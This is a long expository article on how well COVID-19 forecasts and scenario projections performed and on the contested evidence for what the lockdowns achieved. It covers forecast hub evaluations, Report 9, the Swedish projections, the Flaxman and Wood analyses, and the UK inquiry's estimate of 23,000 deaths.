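The multiplier of 40 encourages forecasters to report honest intervals. Raising the top of an interval by one death always adds one point for width, but it removes 40 points whenever the outcome lies above the interval. Forecasters therefore do best to raise the top until they believe the chance of a higher outcome is one in 40, or 2.5%. The same applies at the bottom, which leaves a 95% chance that the outcome falls inside the interval.

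Forecasters can also give several intervals, such as 50%, 80% and 95%. The weighted interval score combines each interval's score with the error of the central estimate.

### Twenty-eight models and their combination

In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Teams sent it forecasts every week in a standard format, before the outcome was known. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

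*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 of the models on their forecasts of weekly deaths, one to four weeks ahead, between April 2020 and October 2021. It compared each model with a simple baseline, which predicted that next week's deaths would equal last week's, with a range based on past changes. It also tested an ensemble forecast, which for most of the period was the median of all the submitted models' forecasts.

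| Model | Error relative to the baseline | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| IHME's later model | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |

Eighteen of the 28 models beat the baseline, and the ensemble did best, with 39% less error than the baseline. Its advantage over the best single models was small, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which models those would be. The ensemble produced the best forecast less often than any other model, yet it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time. An ensemble that takes the median of its models' forecasts is little affected by one extreme forecast.

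Most of the models were overconfident. Only three, including the ensemble, had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes. The Hub had asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most teams assumed a particular future, often without saying so. Only seven of the models explicitly assumed that behaviour would change. Governments kept changing the rules, and Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues found in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions* (2023) that such changes made forecasts less accurate.

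Accuracy also fell quickly the further ahead teams forecast. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. The two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state had about three to four times as much error at that range as at one week, largely because they underestimated the chance of a new rise.

Cramer and colleagues also found a more serious weakness that the averages hide. Models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell within the ensemble's 95% intervals. Cases were harder to forecast than deaths, which follow cases by some weeks. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts and again found that ensembles did best. But coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% as the winter 2020,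 Delta and Omicron waves grew, which is when hospital managers would have most needed accurate forecasts.

Other evaluations are less favourable. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that about two thirds of the case models on the CDC's website did worse than assuming that cases would stay the same, and that ensembles were no better than other approaches. It measured the percentage error of each central estimate and ignored the intervals, so it did not test how well the models expressed uncertainty. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) did evaluate the intervals, for 22 models of deaths during 2021, and also found that most models did worse than a simple baseline, although the CDC's ensemble performed well. There is therefore a much stronger case for combining models than for trusting any one of them.

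*Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, published in October 2025, cites a survey in which 45 of 50 US states and territories said that predictive modelling would be useful in their next emergency. The paper describes shared software for running forecast hubs.

### Report 9 and Sweden

Governments deciding whether to lock down needed to look months ahead and compare policies, so they used scenario projections. These can be meaningfully compared with what happened only if their assumptions turned out to be close to true.

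The best-known projection in Report 9, 510,000 deaths in Great Britain, assumed no measures and no change in behaviour, so the UK's much lower toll neither confirms nor refutes it. The suppression scenarios are somewhat easier to test. At an R0 of 2.4, the main ones projected between 8,700 and 39,000 deaths over two years, and the UK had recorded about 40,000 by the end of June 2020. The UK's lockdown was stricter than the simulated measures but began later in the epidemic.

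Ferguson made a more direct prediction on 25 March 2020, two days after the lockdown began, when he told a committee of MPs that UK deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. Deaths in hospital alone passed that number a month later. The prediction was far too low even though the lockdown it depended on was in place, probably mainly because many more people were already infected than the early case data suggested.

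Rice and colleagues reran CovidSim and found that it would have forecast the UK's first wave well with an R0 of about 3.5. This gives the model's structure only limited support, because they chose that value after seeing the deaths, and it is higher than the 2.8 to 3 that Ferguson's team later estimated. The high R0 may have made up for starting the simulated epidemic too late.

Report 9's critics usually accuse it of exaggeration, and their best evidence comes from Sweden. In April 2020, researchers mainly at Uppsala University adapted Imperial's approach to simulate the Swedish population. Sweden had closed universities and upper secondary schools and banned gatherings of more than 50 people, but had not ordered people to stay at home. The researchers projected that this policy would lead to about 96,000 deaths by the end of June (interval 52,000 to 183,000) and that demand for intensive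 care would peak at more than 40 times normal capacity.

About 5,500 people in Sweden had died of COVID-19 by then. The projection was 17 times as high, and even the bottom of its interval was more than nine times as high. Demand for intensive care peaked at about 550 COVID-19 patients, roughly the number of beds before the pandemic. The comparison is fair because Sweden largely kept the policy in question.

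The researchers had also simulated much stricter measures, which they expected to cut deaths by about two-thirds, to around 32,000. That is still almost six times as many as Sweden had without a lockdown, so the model must have been wrong about more than the official rules. Swedes travelled and met much less than usual without being ordered to, and a model that derives contacts from policy leaves out most of this change. Report 9 has the same weakness, but Imperial did not make the Swedish projection, and that projection's failure cannot be applied directly to Britain, where the first wave was deadlier even with a lockdown.

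### The Omicron scenarios

The British government faced a similar decision in December 2021, when the Omicron variant was doubling every two or three days. England had just introduced "Plan B", which included working from home and wearing masks in more places. Modellers advising SAGE estimated what would happen if the government went no further. In their scenarios, hospital admissions in England peaked at between 3,000 and 10,000 a day, and deaths at between 600 and 6,000 a day.

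Ministers kept to Plan B, so the main policy assumption held. Admissions peaked at a little over 2,000 a day and deaths at under 300, both below the projected range. The modellers had mostly assumed that Omicron was about as severe as Delta, the variant it replaced. On 23 December, the UK Health Security Agency estimated that people with Omicron were 50–70% less likely to need hospital admission than those with Delta. If the modellers had included a scenario with half the severity, its lower end would have been about 1,500 admissions and 300 deaths a day, close to what happened. People had also started to meet less before Christmas.

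In early December, the evidence for a milder virus came mostly from South Africa, where the population was younger and many people had already been infected. Modellers had good reason not to count on a milder virus, but less reason to leave the possibility out. When the journalist Fraser Nelson asked about the omission on Twitter, Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling committee, replied that modellers generally model what policy teams ask for, and that a scenario requiring no action would not help anyone to decide. But a minister choosing whether to impose restrictions needs to know if they might be unnecessary. Leaving out the mild case biases the range of scenarios towards restrictions, even if each scenario is sound.

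### Scenarios that expire

The United States tested scenarios more systematically. It launched the Scenario Modeling Hub in December 2020, alongside the first vaccines, to look further ahead than the Forecast Hub. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* describes how it worked:

1. The organisers choose two things that nobody can predict, such as how many people will accept a vaccine and whether a new variant will spread.
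2. They combine a high and a low assumption for each, which typically gives four scenarios.
3. Every team runs its own model on all the scenarios and submits a range of outcomes for each.
4. The hub combines the teams' results separately for each scenario.

The hub had completed 16 rounds by mid-2023, with projections from three months to two years ahead. Howerton and colleagues found that its scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before an unanticipated variant made them obsolete. While the scenarios' assumptions held, the combined projection was more reliable than any single model, and its intervals contained nearly as many outcomes as they should have.

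The way the hub combined models helps to explain this. If one model gives an interval of 100–200 deaths and another gives 400–500, taking the median of the endpoints gives 250–350, a range to which both models assign a low probability. The Scenario Modeling Hub instead pooled the models' probabilities, which would give an interval of roughly 100–500. Pooling treats disagreement between teams as uncertainty, which is appropriate when they are looking months ahead.

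Twenty-two weeks is long enough to plan a vaccination campaign but much shorter than the 18 months or more for which Report 9 said suppression might be necessary. A government using such projections therefore has to keep asking for new ones.

### Whether forecasting failed

In 2020, John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford, and the statisticians Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner published *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. Cripps and Tanner had also worked on the preprint about IHME's intervals. One of the article's examples was New York, where officials expected to need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but fewer than 19,000 patients were in hospital at the peak. Its long list of causes of forecasting failure, which *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance* reproduces, includes poor data, wrong assumptions, a lack of transparency, "group-think and bandwagon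 effects" and selective reporting.

Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo replied in the same journal that pandemics vary so much in size that a single predicted death toll is almost meaningless, whether or not it proves accurate. They argued that governments should prepare for the extreme outcomes. Their argument is about how to make decisions, and they concede much of the complaint about the forecasts.

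Other modellers defended the projections. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* responds to Vikram Patel, a Harvard professor who had blamed early models for causing panic with "estimates of mountains of dead bodies". It argues that the better models were open about their assumptions and that the highest projected death tolls assumed no interventions. It accepts that modellers could have said plainly that this worst case would never occur.

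The sceptics' numbers were no more accurate. In March 2020, Ioannidis illustrated how mild the pandemic might be by supposing that 1% of Americans would be infected and 0.3% of those would die, which gives about 10,000 deaths. The United States passed that number in early April. Anyone who excuses his figure because it was an illustration has to excuse Report 9 for the same reason.

The claim that forecasting failed is largely right about the long-range American predictions of spring 2020, but too broad for later forecasts. Cramer and colleagues show that a combination of models predicted deaths up to four weeks ahead much better than a simple baseline. Nobody reliably predicted turning points, and Ioannidis's list of causes does not fully explain why. Even with better data and more transparency, forecasters would not have known when people would become frightened or when a new variant would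 appear.

### Projections that prevent their own fulfilment

An alarming projection can also be wrong because people believe it and stay at home, so fewer of them catch the virus and the projected deaths do not happen. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* describes predictions, behaviour and epidemics as evolving together.

Suppose that 100,000 people will die if nobody reacts, and that every 10,000 deaths in a published forecast frighten people enough to prevent 6,000. If *P* is the published number, then

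actual deaths = 100,000 − 0.6 × P

If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people without any reaction to a forecast, and each forecast death makes people cautious enough to prevent 0.6 deaths, then a forecast of 100,000 deaths leads to 40,000 and looks far too high. A forecast of 40,000 leads to 76,000, because people take fewer precautions. Only a forecast of 62,500 comes true. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that, under fairly general conditions, there is a forecast that stays correct after people react to it. To find it, a forecaster has to know how strongly people will react, and nobody knew that in March 2020.

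The effect can also work in the other direction. The Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster* reports that some critics thought IHME's optimism had encouraged leaders to lift stay-at-home orders too soon. If they were right, the low projection helped cause deaths beyond the number it projected.

People can respond to a projection in ways that prevent the outcome it projected. This makes projections hard to judge, and it also gives modellers a convenient excuse for any that turn out too high. In some cases the timing rules that excuse out. A forecast read today can't prevent tomorrow's deaths, so people's responses can't explain why up to 76% of states fell outside IHME's next-day intervals.

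In other cases, researchers can check whether and when people changed their behaviour. Woody and colleagues' phone data show that Texans began to stay at home well before the state had many deaths, and many Texan cities issued their own orders before the state did. A modeller who blames behaviour for an error can rerun the model with the contacts people actually had. If the result is still far from the recorded deaths, something else was wrong.

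A change in behaviour may also be one the modeller should have anticipated. The University of Illinois reopened its campus in autumn 2020 with the help of a model by two physicists, Nigel Goldenfeld and Sergei Maslov. The model accounted for students going to parties, but nearly 800 students soon tested positive, more than it had projected by Thanksgiving. Some students had gone to parties after testing positive and being told to isolate. Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2021) quotes Goldenfeld: "What we didn't anticipate was that they would break the law." These students were not reacting to the projection. The modellers had assumed that people would follow an order, and the university had relied on that assumption when it reopened.

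## Studies of what the lockdowns changed

Researchers asking what the lockdowns achieved also have to consider whether people obeyed the orders and whether they would have stayed at home without them. Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths left out voluntary caution, so researchers cannot attribute the whole gap between that figure and the UK's actual deaths to the lockdown. Nobody can observe how many people would have died in a Britain that did not lock down, which is what one would need to know to work out how many lives the lockdown saved.

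Comparing countries does not easily solve this problem. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* explains that governments introduced NPIs in response to their own case numbers, so a strict lockdown may be a result of a severe epidemic as well as a way to curb it. Governments also combined measures in different ways, and researchers could not randomly assign lockdowns to countries.

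Researchers also differ in what they compare a lockdown with. Some compare it with no response at all and others with voluntary distancing, while the UK's public inquiry asked what would have happened if the same lockdown had started a week earlier. An accurate estimate for one of these comparisons can be of little use for the others.

### Working back from deaths

The most influential estimate came from Imperial, where Ferguson was one of its authors. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, studied 11 European countries. They released a first version, known as Report 13, a week after the UK locked down, and Nature published a revised one in June with data up to 4 May. They used deaths because countries tested too differently for case counts to be comparable. Their method had four steps:

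1. They assumed an IFR and a range of delays between infection and death.
2. They worked out how many people must have caught the virus several weeks earlier to produce the recorded deaths.
3. They gave each country its own starting value of R, and let R change only on days when the government introduced one of five measures: advice on social distancing, self-isolation, school closure, a ban on public events, or a lockdown.
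4. They estimated how much each measure reduced R, assuming that it had a similar proportional effect in every country.

If the measures prevent shares e₁, e₂ and so on of transmission, then

R = R0 × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × …

On average, R fell from 3.8 to 0.66, a reduction of 82%. Flaxman and colleagues attributed an 81% reduction to lockdown (95% interval 75% to 87%) and said they could not separate the effects of the other four measures. An 81% reduction takes R from 3.8 to 0.72, so the other measures account for only the further drop to 0.66.

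"Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe" estimated that the measures had prevented 3.1 million deaths by 4 May. Most of that figure follows from the assumption that R would otherwise have stayed at its starting value, rather than from evidence about lockdowns. The paper estimated that 12–15 million people, or 3.2–4.0% of the population, had caught the virus, which implies a total population of about 375 million. With R0 at 3.8, the final-size equation predicts that almost all of them would be infected, and 3.1 million deaths is 0.8% of 375 million. The estimate is therefore roughly the population multiplied by the IFR, much like the 510,000 deaths in Report 9.

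Flaxman and colleagues called this comparison "illustrative only", since people would have become more careful without being told to. They also noted that overwhelmed hospitals would have raised the IFR, an effect that pushes the error in the other direction. Others used the numbers less carefully. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state cited the paper in a legal case as evidence that its policy had saved 120,000 lives, about 1% of Belgium's population.

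### Sweden and the last measure

Sweden was the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown, yet its deaths also fell. The published model could fit Sweden's deaths because Flaxman and colleagues had allowed the last measure in each country an extra country-specific effect. Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, reran the code and found that the model estimated a ban on public events to have reduced transmission by 71% in Sweden but by less than 2% in the other ten countries. The estimate for Sweden's ban was nearly as large as the estimated effect of lockdowns elsewhere.

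They suspected that the model attributed most of the fall in R to whichever measure came last, and tested this by changing how they classified Sweden's measures. It is debatable whether Sweden closed its schools, since only older students had moved online. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and Imperial had used each date in a different version of the model. Depending on these choices, the last measure was the ban on gatherings, the school closure or the advice on distancing, and whichever came last appeared to have caused most of the fall in R.

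The underlying problem is identifiability, meaning whether the data can distinguish one explanation from another. In the UK, the model has the lockdown and the events ban starting on the same day. Suppose that R fell from 3.0 to 0.75. Both of these explanations fit perfectly:

Lockdown prevents 75%, the ban nothing: 3.0 × 0.25 = 0.75

Each prevents 50%: 3.0 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

British deaths cannot help anyone choose between them. The answer has to come from other countries or from the modeller's assumptions.

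Flaxman's team accepted part of this in a reply that Nature published with the criticism. They agreed that they should have been more explicit about Sweden, and that nobody could separate the measures' effects using one country alone. In Italy, for example, no measure stood out. But they argued that looking at many countries together revealed an effect of lockdown. The probability that lockdown was the most effective of the five measures was 76% in the simplest version of the model, which had no country-specific effects, and between 96% and 100% in their other versions.

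They also tested the method on simulated epidemics. They kept the real dates of the measures in all 11 countries, gave one measure a large effect and the others small ones, and added a change in behaviour at a random time that the model did not include. The method correctly identified the measure with the large effect. However, the real problem is harder. People probably became more afraid in the same days as governments acted, because both were responding to the same news, and a change in behaviour at that time is much harder to separate from the effect of a lockdown than one at a random time.

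Vincent Chin and three critics of COVID-19 forecasting, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, made a broader objection. They compared two of Imperial's own models on 14 European countries. In the first, R changed when governments introduced measures, as described above. In the second, which Imperial had used for the United States, R depended on how much people moved around, as measured by phone data. Lockdown was the most effective measure in the first model but had little or no benefit in the second, because R was already very low by the time most governments imposed it. The second model also fitted the data better.

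This is strong evidence that the 81% depends on the structure of the model, but weak evidence that lockdowns did nothing. A lockdown works by keeping people at home, so once a model accounts for how much people moved, little effect remains to be attributed to the lockdown itself. The phone data cannot show whether people stayed at home because of the law, official advice or fear. Flaxman's team later acknowledged that government measures and mobility are confounded, meaning that their effects are hard to separate because they changed together.

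Other critics, including Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) in a commentary on Flaxman's paper, thought it had overlooked immunity, which lowers R automatically as fewer people remain susceptible. In the simplest model this effect is small so early in an epidemic, because with 4% of people infected R falls by only 4%, from 3.8 to about 3.65. It could be much larger if people vary greatly in how easily they catch the virus. Another group refitted the model on that assumption, and the estimated death toll without interventions fell from 3.2 million to 262,000. But if immunity had caused most of the decline in spring, Europe should not have had such large waves the following autumn and winter.

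### When infections began to fall

Simon Wood, a statistician at Edinburgh, tried to avoid most of these assumptions by asking only when infections peaked. If infections were already falling by 23 March, the lockdown cannot have been necessary to start the decline.

In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood (2021) looked for smooth curves of past infections that could have produced the daily deaths, given how long the disease takes to kill. Unlike Flaxman, he did not require R to change on particular dates. He concluded that UK infections in people who later died were falling before 24 March, the first full day of lockdown. In Sweden, these infections began to fall only a day or two later than in the UK. He got the same result for the UK when he used Flaxman's model with looser assumptions about R.

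The basic idea can be checked by hand, as the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson do in their newsletter article *When the Curve Turned — and the Silence Began* (2026). British deaths peaked on 8 April, and subtracting a typical delay of three weeks between infection and death puts the peak of infections at about 18 March. The answer is sensitive to the delay, but the delay would have to be as short as 16 days to bring the peak to 23 March. Flaxman and colleagues themselves assumed an average of more than three weeks.

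Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, extended the argument to other European countries. Heneghan and Jefferson report that the study found infections had peaked before the restrictions in 15 of 17 lockdowns across ten countries, including all three in England. Wood and colleagues also point out that deaths, intensive care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked in the UK by 10 April, only 18 days after the lockdown was announced.

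Other statisticians replied in *Discussion of ‘Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response’* (2025). One group objected that daily deaths alone cannot settle when infections peaked, and that anyone claiming an early peak should check it against mobility data, antibody surveys and use of health services. They also wanted an explanation of why infections had fallen. Jason Wyse and colleagues found that Wood's code worked well on a year and a half of Irish deaths, but asked whether its smoothness assumption might blur a sudden change. If infections had risen until 23 March and then dropped sharply, a smooth curve might have to start bending several days too soon.

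Wyse and colleagues also doubted that the method could have helped in March 2020, when there were few deaths to analyse and nobody had yet published the delay estimates it uses. This is a fair defence of the people who had to decide at the time, but it has no bearing on when infections peaked.

Measures taken before the lockdown could explain an early peak in the UK. The government introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March, announced school closures, and told pubs and restaurants to close on 20 March. Wood's results therefore suggest that measures short of a lockdown, together with people's own caution, may have been enough to push R below 1. An early peak in all infections is also in doubt because he reconstructed only fatal infections, which would have peaked sooner if elderly people became careful before everyone else.

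Even if Wood is right, the lockdown may have saved many lives by pushing R further below 1. With a generation time of 6.5 days, infections take about three months to halve when R is 0.95, but only ten or eleven days when R is 0.65. A government that stopped at 0.95 would have had a slowly shrinking epidemic near its peak for most of the spring. Wood and Ernst Wit concede in a later paper that an early peak does not imply that lockdowns had no effect.

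### Fear and the law

Economists could separate the effects of voluntary caution and legal orders more directly, because American states and counties issued stay-at-home orders at different times and some never did. Neighbouring places with the same news and the same local outbreak could therefore be under different rules.

Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, economists at the University of Chicago, used phone data on visits to more than two million businesses. They compared businesses within the same commuting area but on different sides of a boundary where one side had an order and the other did not. Visits fell by 60% overall, and the legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that. In round numbers:

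| | Visits before | Visits after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an order | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| Without an order | 100 | 47 | −53 |
| Difference due to the order | | | −7 |

A researcher who looked only at the first row would credit the order with the whole fall of 60. Avoiding this error is the main advantage of the design, known as difference-in-differences. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* tested three methods on American data and found that methods without an explicit comparison group tended to overestimate the effects of interventions on infections, because people were changing their behaviour voluntarily at the same time. Flaxman's model also lacks an explicit comparison group.

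Asger Andersen and colleagues found a similar result when they compared bank transactions in Denmark and Sweden. Spending fell by about 25% in Sweden, which stayed largely open, and by 4 percentage points more in Denmark, which shut down. But by the end of June, Sweden had about five times as many COVID-19 deaths per head as Denmark. The shutdown did not necessarily cause this gap, since Denmark had acted earlier in its epidemic and other differences between the countries may have contributed. Still, the gap is a good reason not to assume that a shutdown with a small effect on spending also has a small effect on deaths.

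Visits to shops are also an imperfect measure of infection risk. Someone may stop going to restaurants voluntarily but keep visiting friends until the law forbids it, and phone data on visits to businesses would miss that effect of the law. Orders may also persuade people across the boundary that the danger is serious, in which case the comparison underestimates the orders' effect. American orders were often weakly enforced, so the estimate may not apply to Britain or Italy.

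The best behavioural evidence for Britain is a survey that Christopher Jarvis and colleagues at LSHTM carried out between 24 and 27 March. Adults reported an average of 2.8 contacts a day, compared with 10.8 in a survey from before the pandemic. The team estimated that this drop would reduce R to about 0.6. The survey confirms that contacts during the lockdown were low enough to shrink the epidemic, but because it began the day after the lockdown was announced, it can't show how much of the drop had already happened by then.

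### Two reviews with opposite headlines

In August 2023 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published the largest review of the evidence. The society concluded that stricter distancing measures, such as stay-at-home orders and limits on gatherings, were the most effective, and that most studies found combinations of measures had slowed or stopped transmission.

The Royal Society's reviewers acknowledged that almost all the studies they covered were observational and that they found no setting where only one distancing measure was in force. A large number of studies does not help much if most of them share the same bias. An earlier meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical public health interventions against COVID-19*, looked for experiments and close substitutes, but almost every study it included compared the trend in one place before and after a measure.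 That comparison would count anything else that changed at the same time, including fear, as part of the measure's effect. The Royal Society review also left out economic and social costs, so it cannot show that lockdowns were worthwhile.

Three economists, Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke, concluded almost the opposite. Their first version, in January 2022, estimated that lockdowns had reduced COVID-19 deaths in Europe and the United States by 0.2% in spring 2020. A later version raised this to 3.2%, or about 6,000 deaths in Europe. They excluded studies based on epidemic models and compared the effect of compulsory measures with that of recommendations alone.

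That comparison is useful for a government deciding whether to turn advice into law. But they defined a lockdown as any compulsory NPI, even a single one, which is very different from what most people mean by the word. Ferguson objected that such measures change the rate of transmission, so researchers should look for an effect on the epidemic's growth and not on total deaths. A small effect on transmission can have a large effect on deaths because it compounds. If a measure prevents 10% of transmission, then after ten generations of infection, or about two months, there are

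1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

fewer new infections. A 3.2% reduction in deaths would therefore imply that compulsory measures had hardly any effect on transmission, unless people without them would have become much more cautious as deaths rose. That second possibility is plausible, and it would mean that the lockdowns partly replaced caution that people would have shown later, after more deaths.

Jan Brauner and colleagues modelled 41 countries, and their results fell between those of the two reviews. They estimated that closing schools and universities, closing businesses and limiting gatherings each had a substantial effect, and that a stay-at-home order reduced transmission by only about a further 13%. This lower figure conflicts less with Flaxman's 81% than it appears to, because Flaxman's estimate for "lockdown" includes much of what happened around the time of the order, whereas Brauner's covers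 only what the order added to existing closures.

Newer reviews are mostly more cautious about pooling results. *The methodologies to assess the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions during COVID-19* found that several meta-analyses had each used a different subset of studies, and attributed this to the variety of methods. *Non-pharmaceutical interventions to reduce COVID-19 transmission in the UK* describes the evidence as mainly observational. The studies in *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* varied so much that the reviewers summarised them in words. Many of the modelling studies gave no numerical effect with an interval. Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, estimated the combined effect of each set of measures,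 which avoids having to separate the effects of individual measures.

These methods agree that people across Europe and the United States cut their contacts drastically in March 2020, which pushed R below 1 in all 11 of Flaxman's countries. Much of the change was voluntary or followed from advice and partial closures. No one has established how much a compulsory order to stay at home added. For the UK in the days before 23 March, Flaxman's model has R well above 1 while Wood's reconstruction has infections already falling, so they cannot both be right about that period.

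### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry took a side in this dispute, perhaps unintentionally. Its November 2025 announcement, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, said that a mandatory lockdown "on or immediately after 16 March" would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The executive summary of the report said that modelling had "established" this, and put the reduction at 48%.

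The number came from Ferguson's evidence and a 2021 paper by Edward Knock and other researchers, mostly at Imperial. They fitted a compartmental model to deaths, hospital admissions and test results in seven English regions. They estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400). So even if every assumption in the model is right, an earlier lockdown could have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

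Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, had already examined this model. Its simplest version divides each region's population into 684 groups, and they warned that so much detail brings in assumptions whose interactions are hard to check. Knock and colleagues had concluded from it that only full lockdowns brought R below 1, and that R was far above 1 in every region on the eve of the first. Wood and Wit rewrote the model's code independently and found that, without very strong assumptions, R was probably below 1 some days before that lockdown. They concluded that there was "no sound basis" for using the model to estimate deaths under different lockdown dates.

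In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation raised two further problems in a letter to the inquiry, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. It said that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the certainty of the estimate, and that the inquiry had described the wrong scenario. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown a week earlier, which Knock's paper had not made explicit. The 23,000 figure therefore refers to a scenario in which Britain began distancing on 9 March and locked down on 16 March.

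The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted the first point in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, agreeing that "established" was too definitive. He noted that the main report had said an earlier lockdown "could have" reduced deaths by 23,000, and said the finding about timing rested on all the evidence. He replied to the second point that Ferguson's clarification "does not change the position".

The meaning of the estimated 48% reduction in deaths depends on whether the whole response or only the lockdown is moved a week earlier. If the whole response had come a week earlier, while infections were doubling every four days, the epidemic would have been about 70% smaller when the response began, so a 48% reduction in deaths is not implausibly large. But if ministers had skipped the voluntary stage and locked down on 16 March, they would have avoided only the infections that a lockdown could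 have prevented over the following week, when people were already cutting their contacts. The reduction in deaths would then probably have been smaller, and smaller still if Wood is right that infections peaked that week.

Heneghan and Jefferson reject the inquiry's reasoning more generally. On the day the report appeared, they complained in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025) that it "often takes premises at face value" and gave too little justification for its verdict of "too little, too late". Their March 2026 newsletter adds the argument about timing, that governments "claimed credit for trends already in motion". This seriously challenges an estimate that depends on how fast infections were growing. But the trends were not independent of government, which had been telling people to keep apart since 16 March. Heneghan and Jefferson also criticise others for abandoning control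 groups, although subtracting three weeks from the date of peak deaths involves no control group either.

Johnston (2026) reports their objections to the 23,000 figure itself in the GB News article *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They argued that the model relies on untestable assumptions and mixes the effects of legal restrictions with those of voluntary changes in behaviour. Both points are sound, and the regulator's letter supports the second. They also reportedly said that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed study published in a scientific journal, which is wrong, since Knock's paper appeared in *Science Translational Medicine*. However, Wood and Wit reached a different result with the same model, even though the paper had been peer-reviewed.

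Tom Whipple, a Times columnist quoted in Phillips's *All I want for Christmas is a functional COVID inquiry #1*, objected that confident models assume people would carry on as usual while thousands died around them. This is a good objection to Flaxman's figure of 3.1 million but a poor one to the figure of 23,000, which compares two scenarios in which Britain responds at different times. The inquiry did not claim that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths over the whole pandemic. The BBC notes that this is very difficult to tell, because later waves depended on many other things.

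An earlier response would very probably have reduced deaths in the first wave, since even Wood's reconstruction has infections growing until mid-March. The size of the reduction depends on whether people would have followed the advice as readily a week earlier, on 9 March, when the authorities had announced fewer than ten deaths in the UK and Italy had not yet locked down the whole country.

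## The arguments for and against acting on unvalidated models

An earlier response would probably have saved lives, but ministers could not know that in early March 2020. This does not settle whether they should have restricted people's lives based on models that nobody had checked, because a decision's results do not show whether it was reasonable when it was made. Scientists were arguing about this in public the day after Report 9 came out.

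### Ioannidis and Lipsitch

Ioannidis (2020) warned of "a once-in-a-century evidence fiasco" in *A fiasco in the making*, published on 17 March in the American health news outlet STAT. He wrote that governments were adopting drastic measures without knowing whether they were missing infections by a factor of three or 300. He considered the official death rate of 3.4% meaningless because people with severe symptoms were more likely to be tested than people with mild ones.

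He made his own estimate of the fatality rate from the Diamond Princess cruise ship. Seven of about 700 infected people on board had died, or 1%, but many of the passengers were elderly. Adjusting for the ages of the US population gave him 0.125%. Seven deaths is very little evidence, and some passengers might still die, so he gave a range of 0.05% to 1%. At the bottom of that range, COVID-19 would be less deadly than seasonal influenza. He compared a world in lockdown to an elephant that jumps off a cliff to escape a house cat.

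Ioannidis also doubted that the measures would work. Children kept out of school might spend more time with elderly relatives, and weak measures might keep hospitals overwhelmed for longer. He wanted governments to repeatedly test random samples of the population to find out how many people had the virus.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, replied the next day. Lipsitch (2020), in *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19*, agreed that the data were poor but argued that the decision did not depend on the missing numbers. The demand for hospital care is the product of two unknowns:

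severe cases = infections × share of infections that become severe

If a country misses nine infections in ten, the disease is ten times milder than it looks but also ten times more common, so the number of severe cases, which was visible, is the same. Scaled up to the US population, the critical cases at Wuhan's peak would have filled every intensive care bed in the United States. The Harvard Gazette reports a comparison with Guangzhou, which acted early in its epidemic and needed only a hundredth as many beds at its peak.

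This argument would fail if the virus had already infected most people harmlessly, because the epidemic would then soon end by itself. Lipsitch replied that with an R0 of about 2, nearly half the population would have to be immune, and that countries with good testing were far below that level. Infections would therefore grow again wherever governments lifted their measures.

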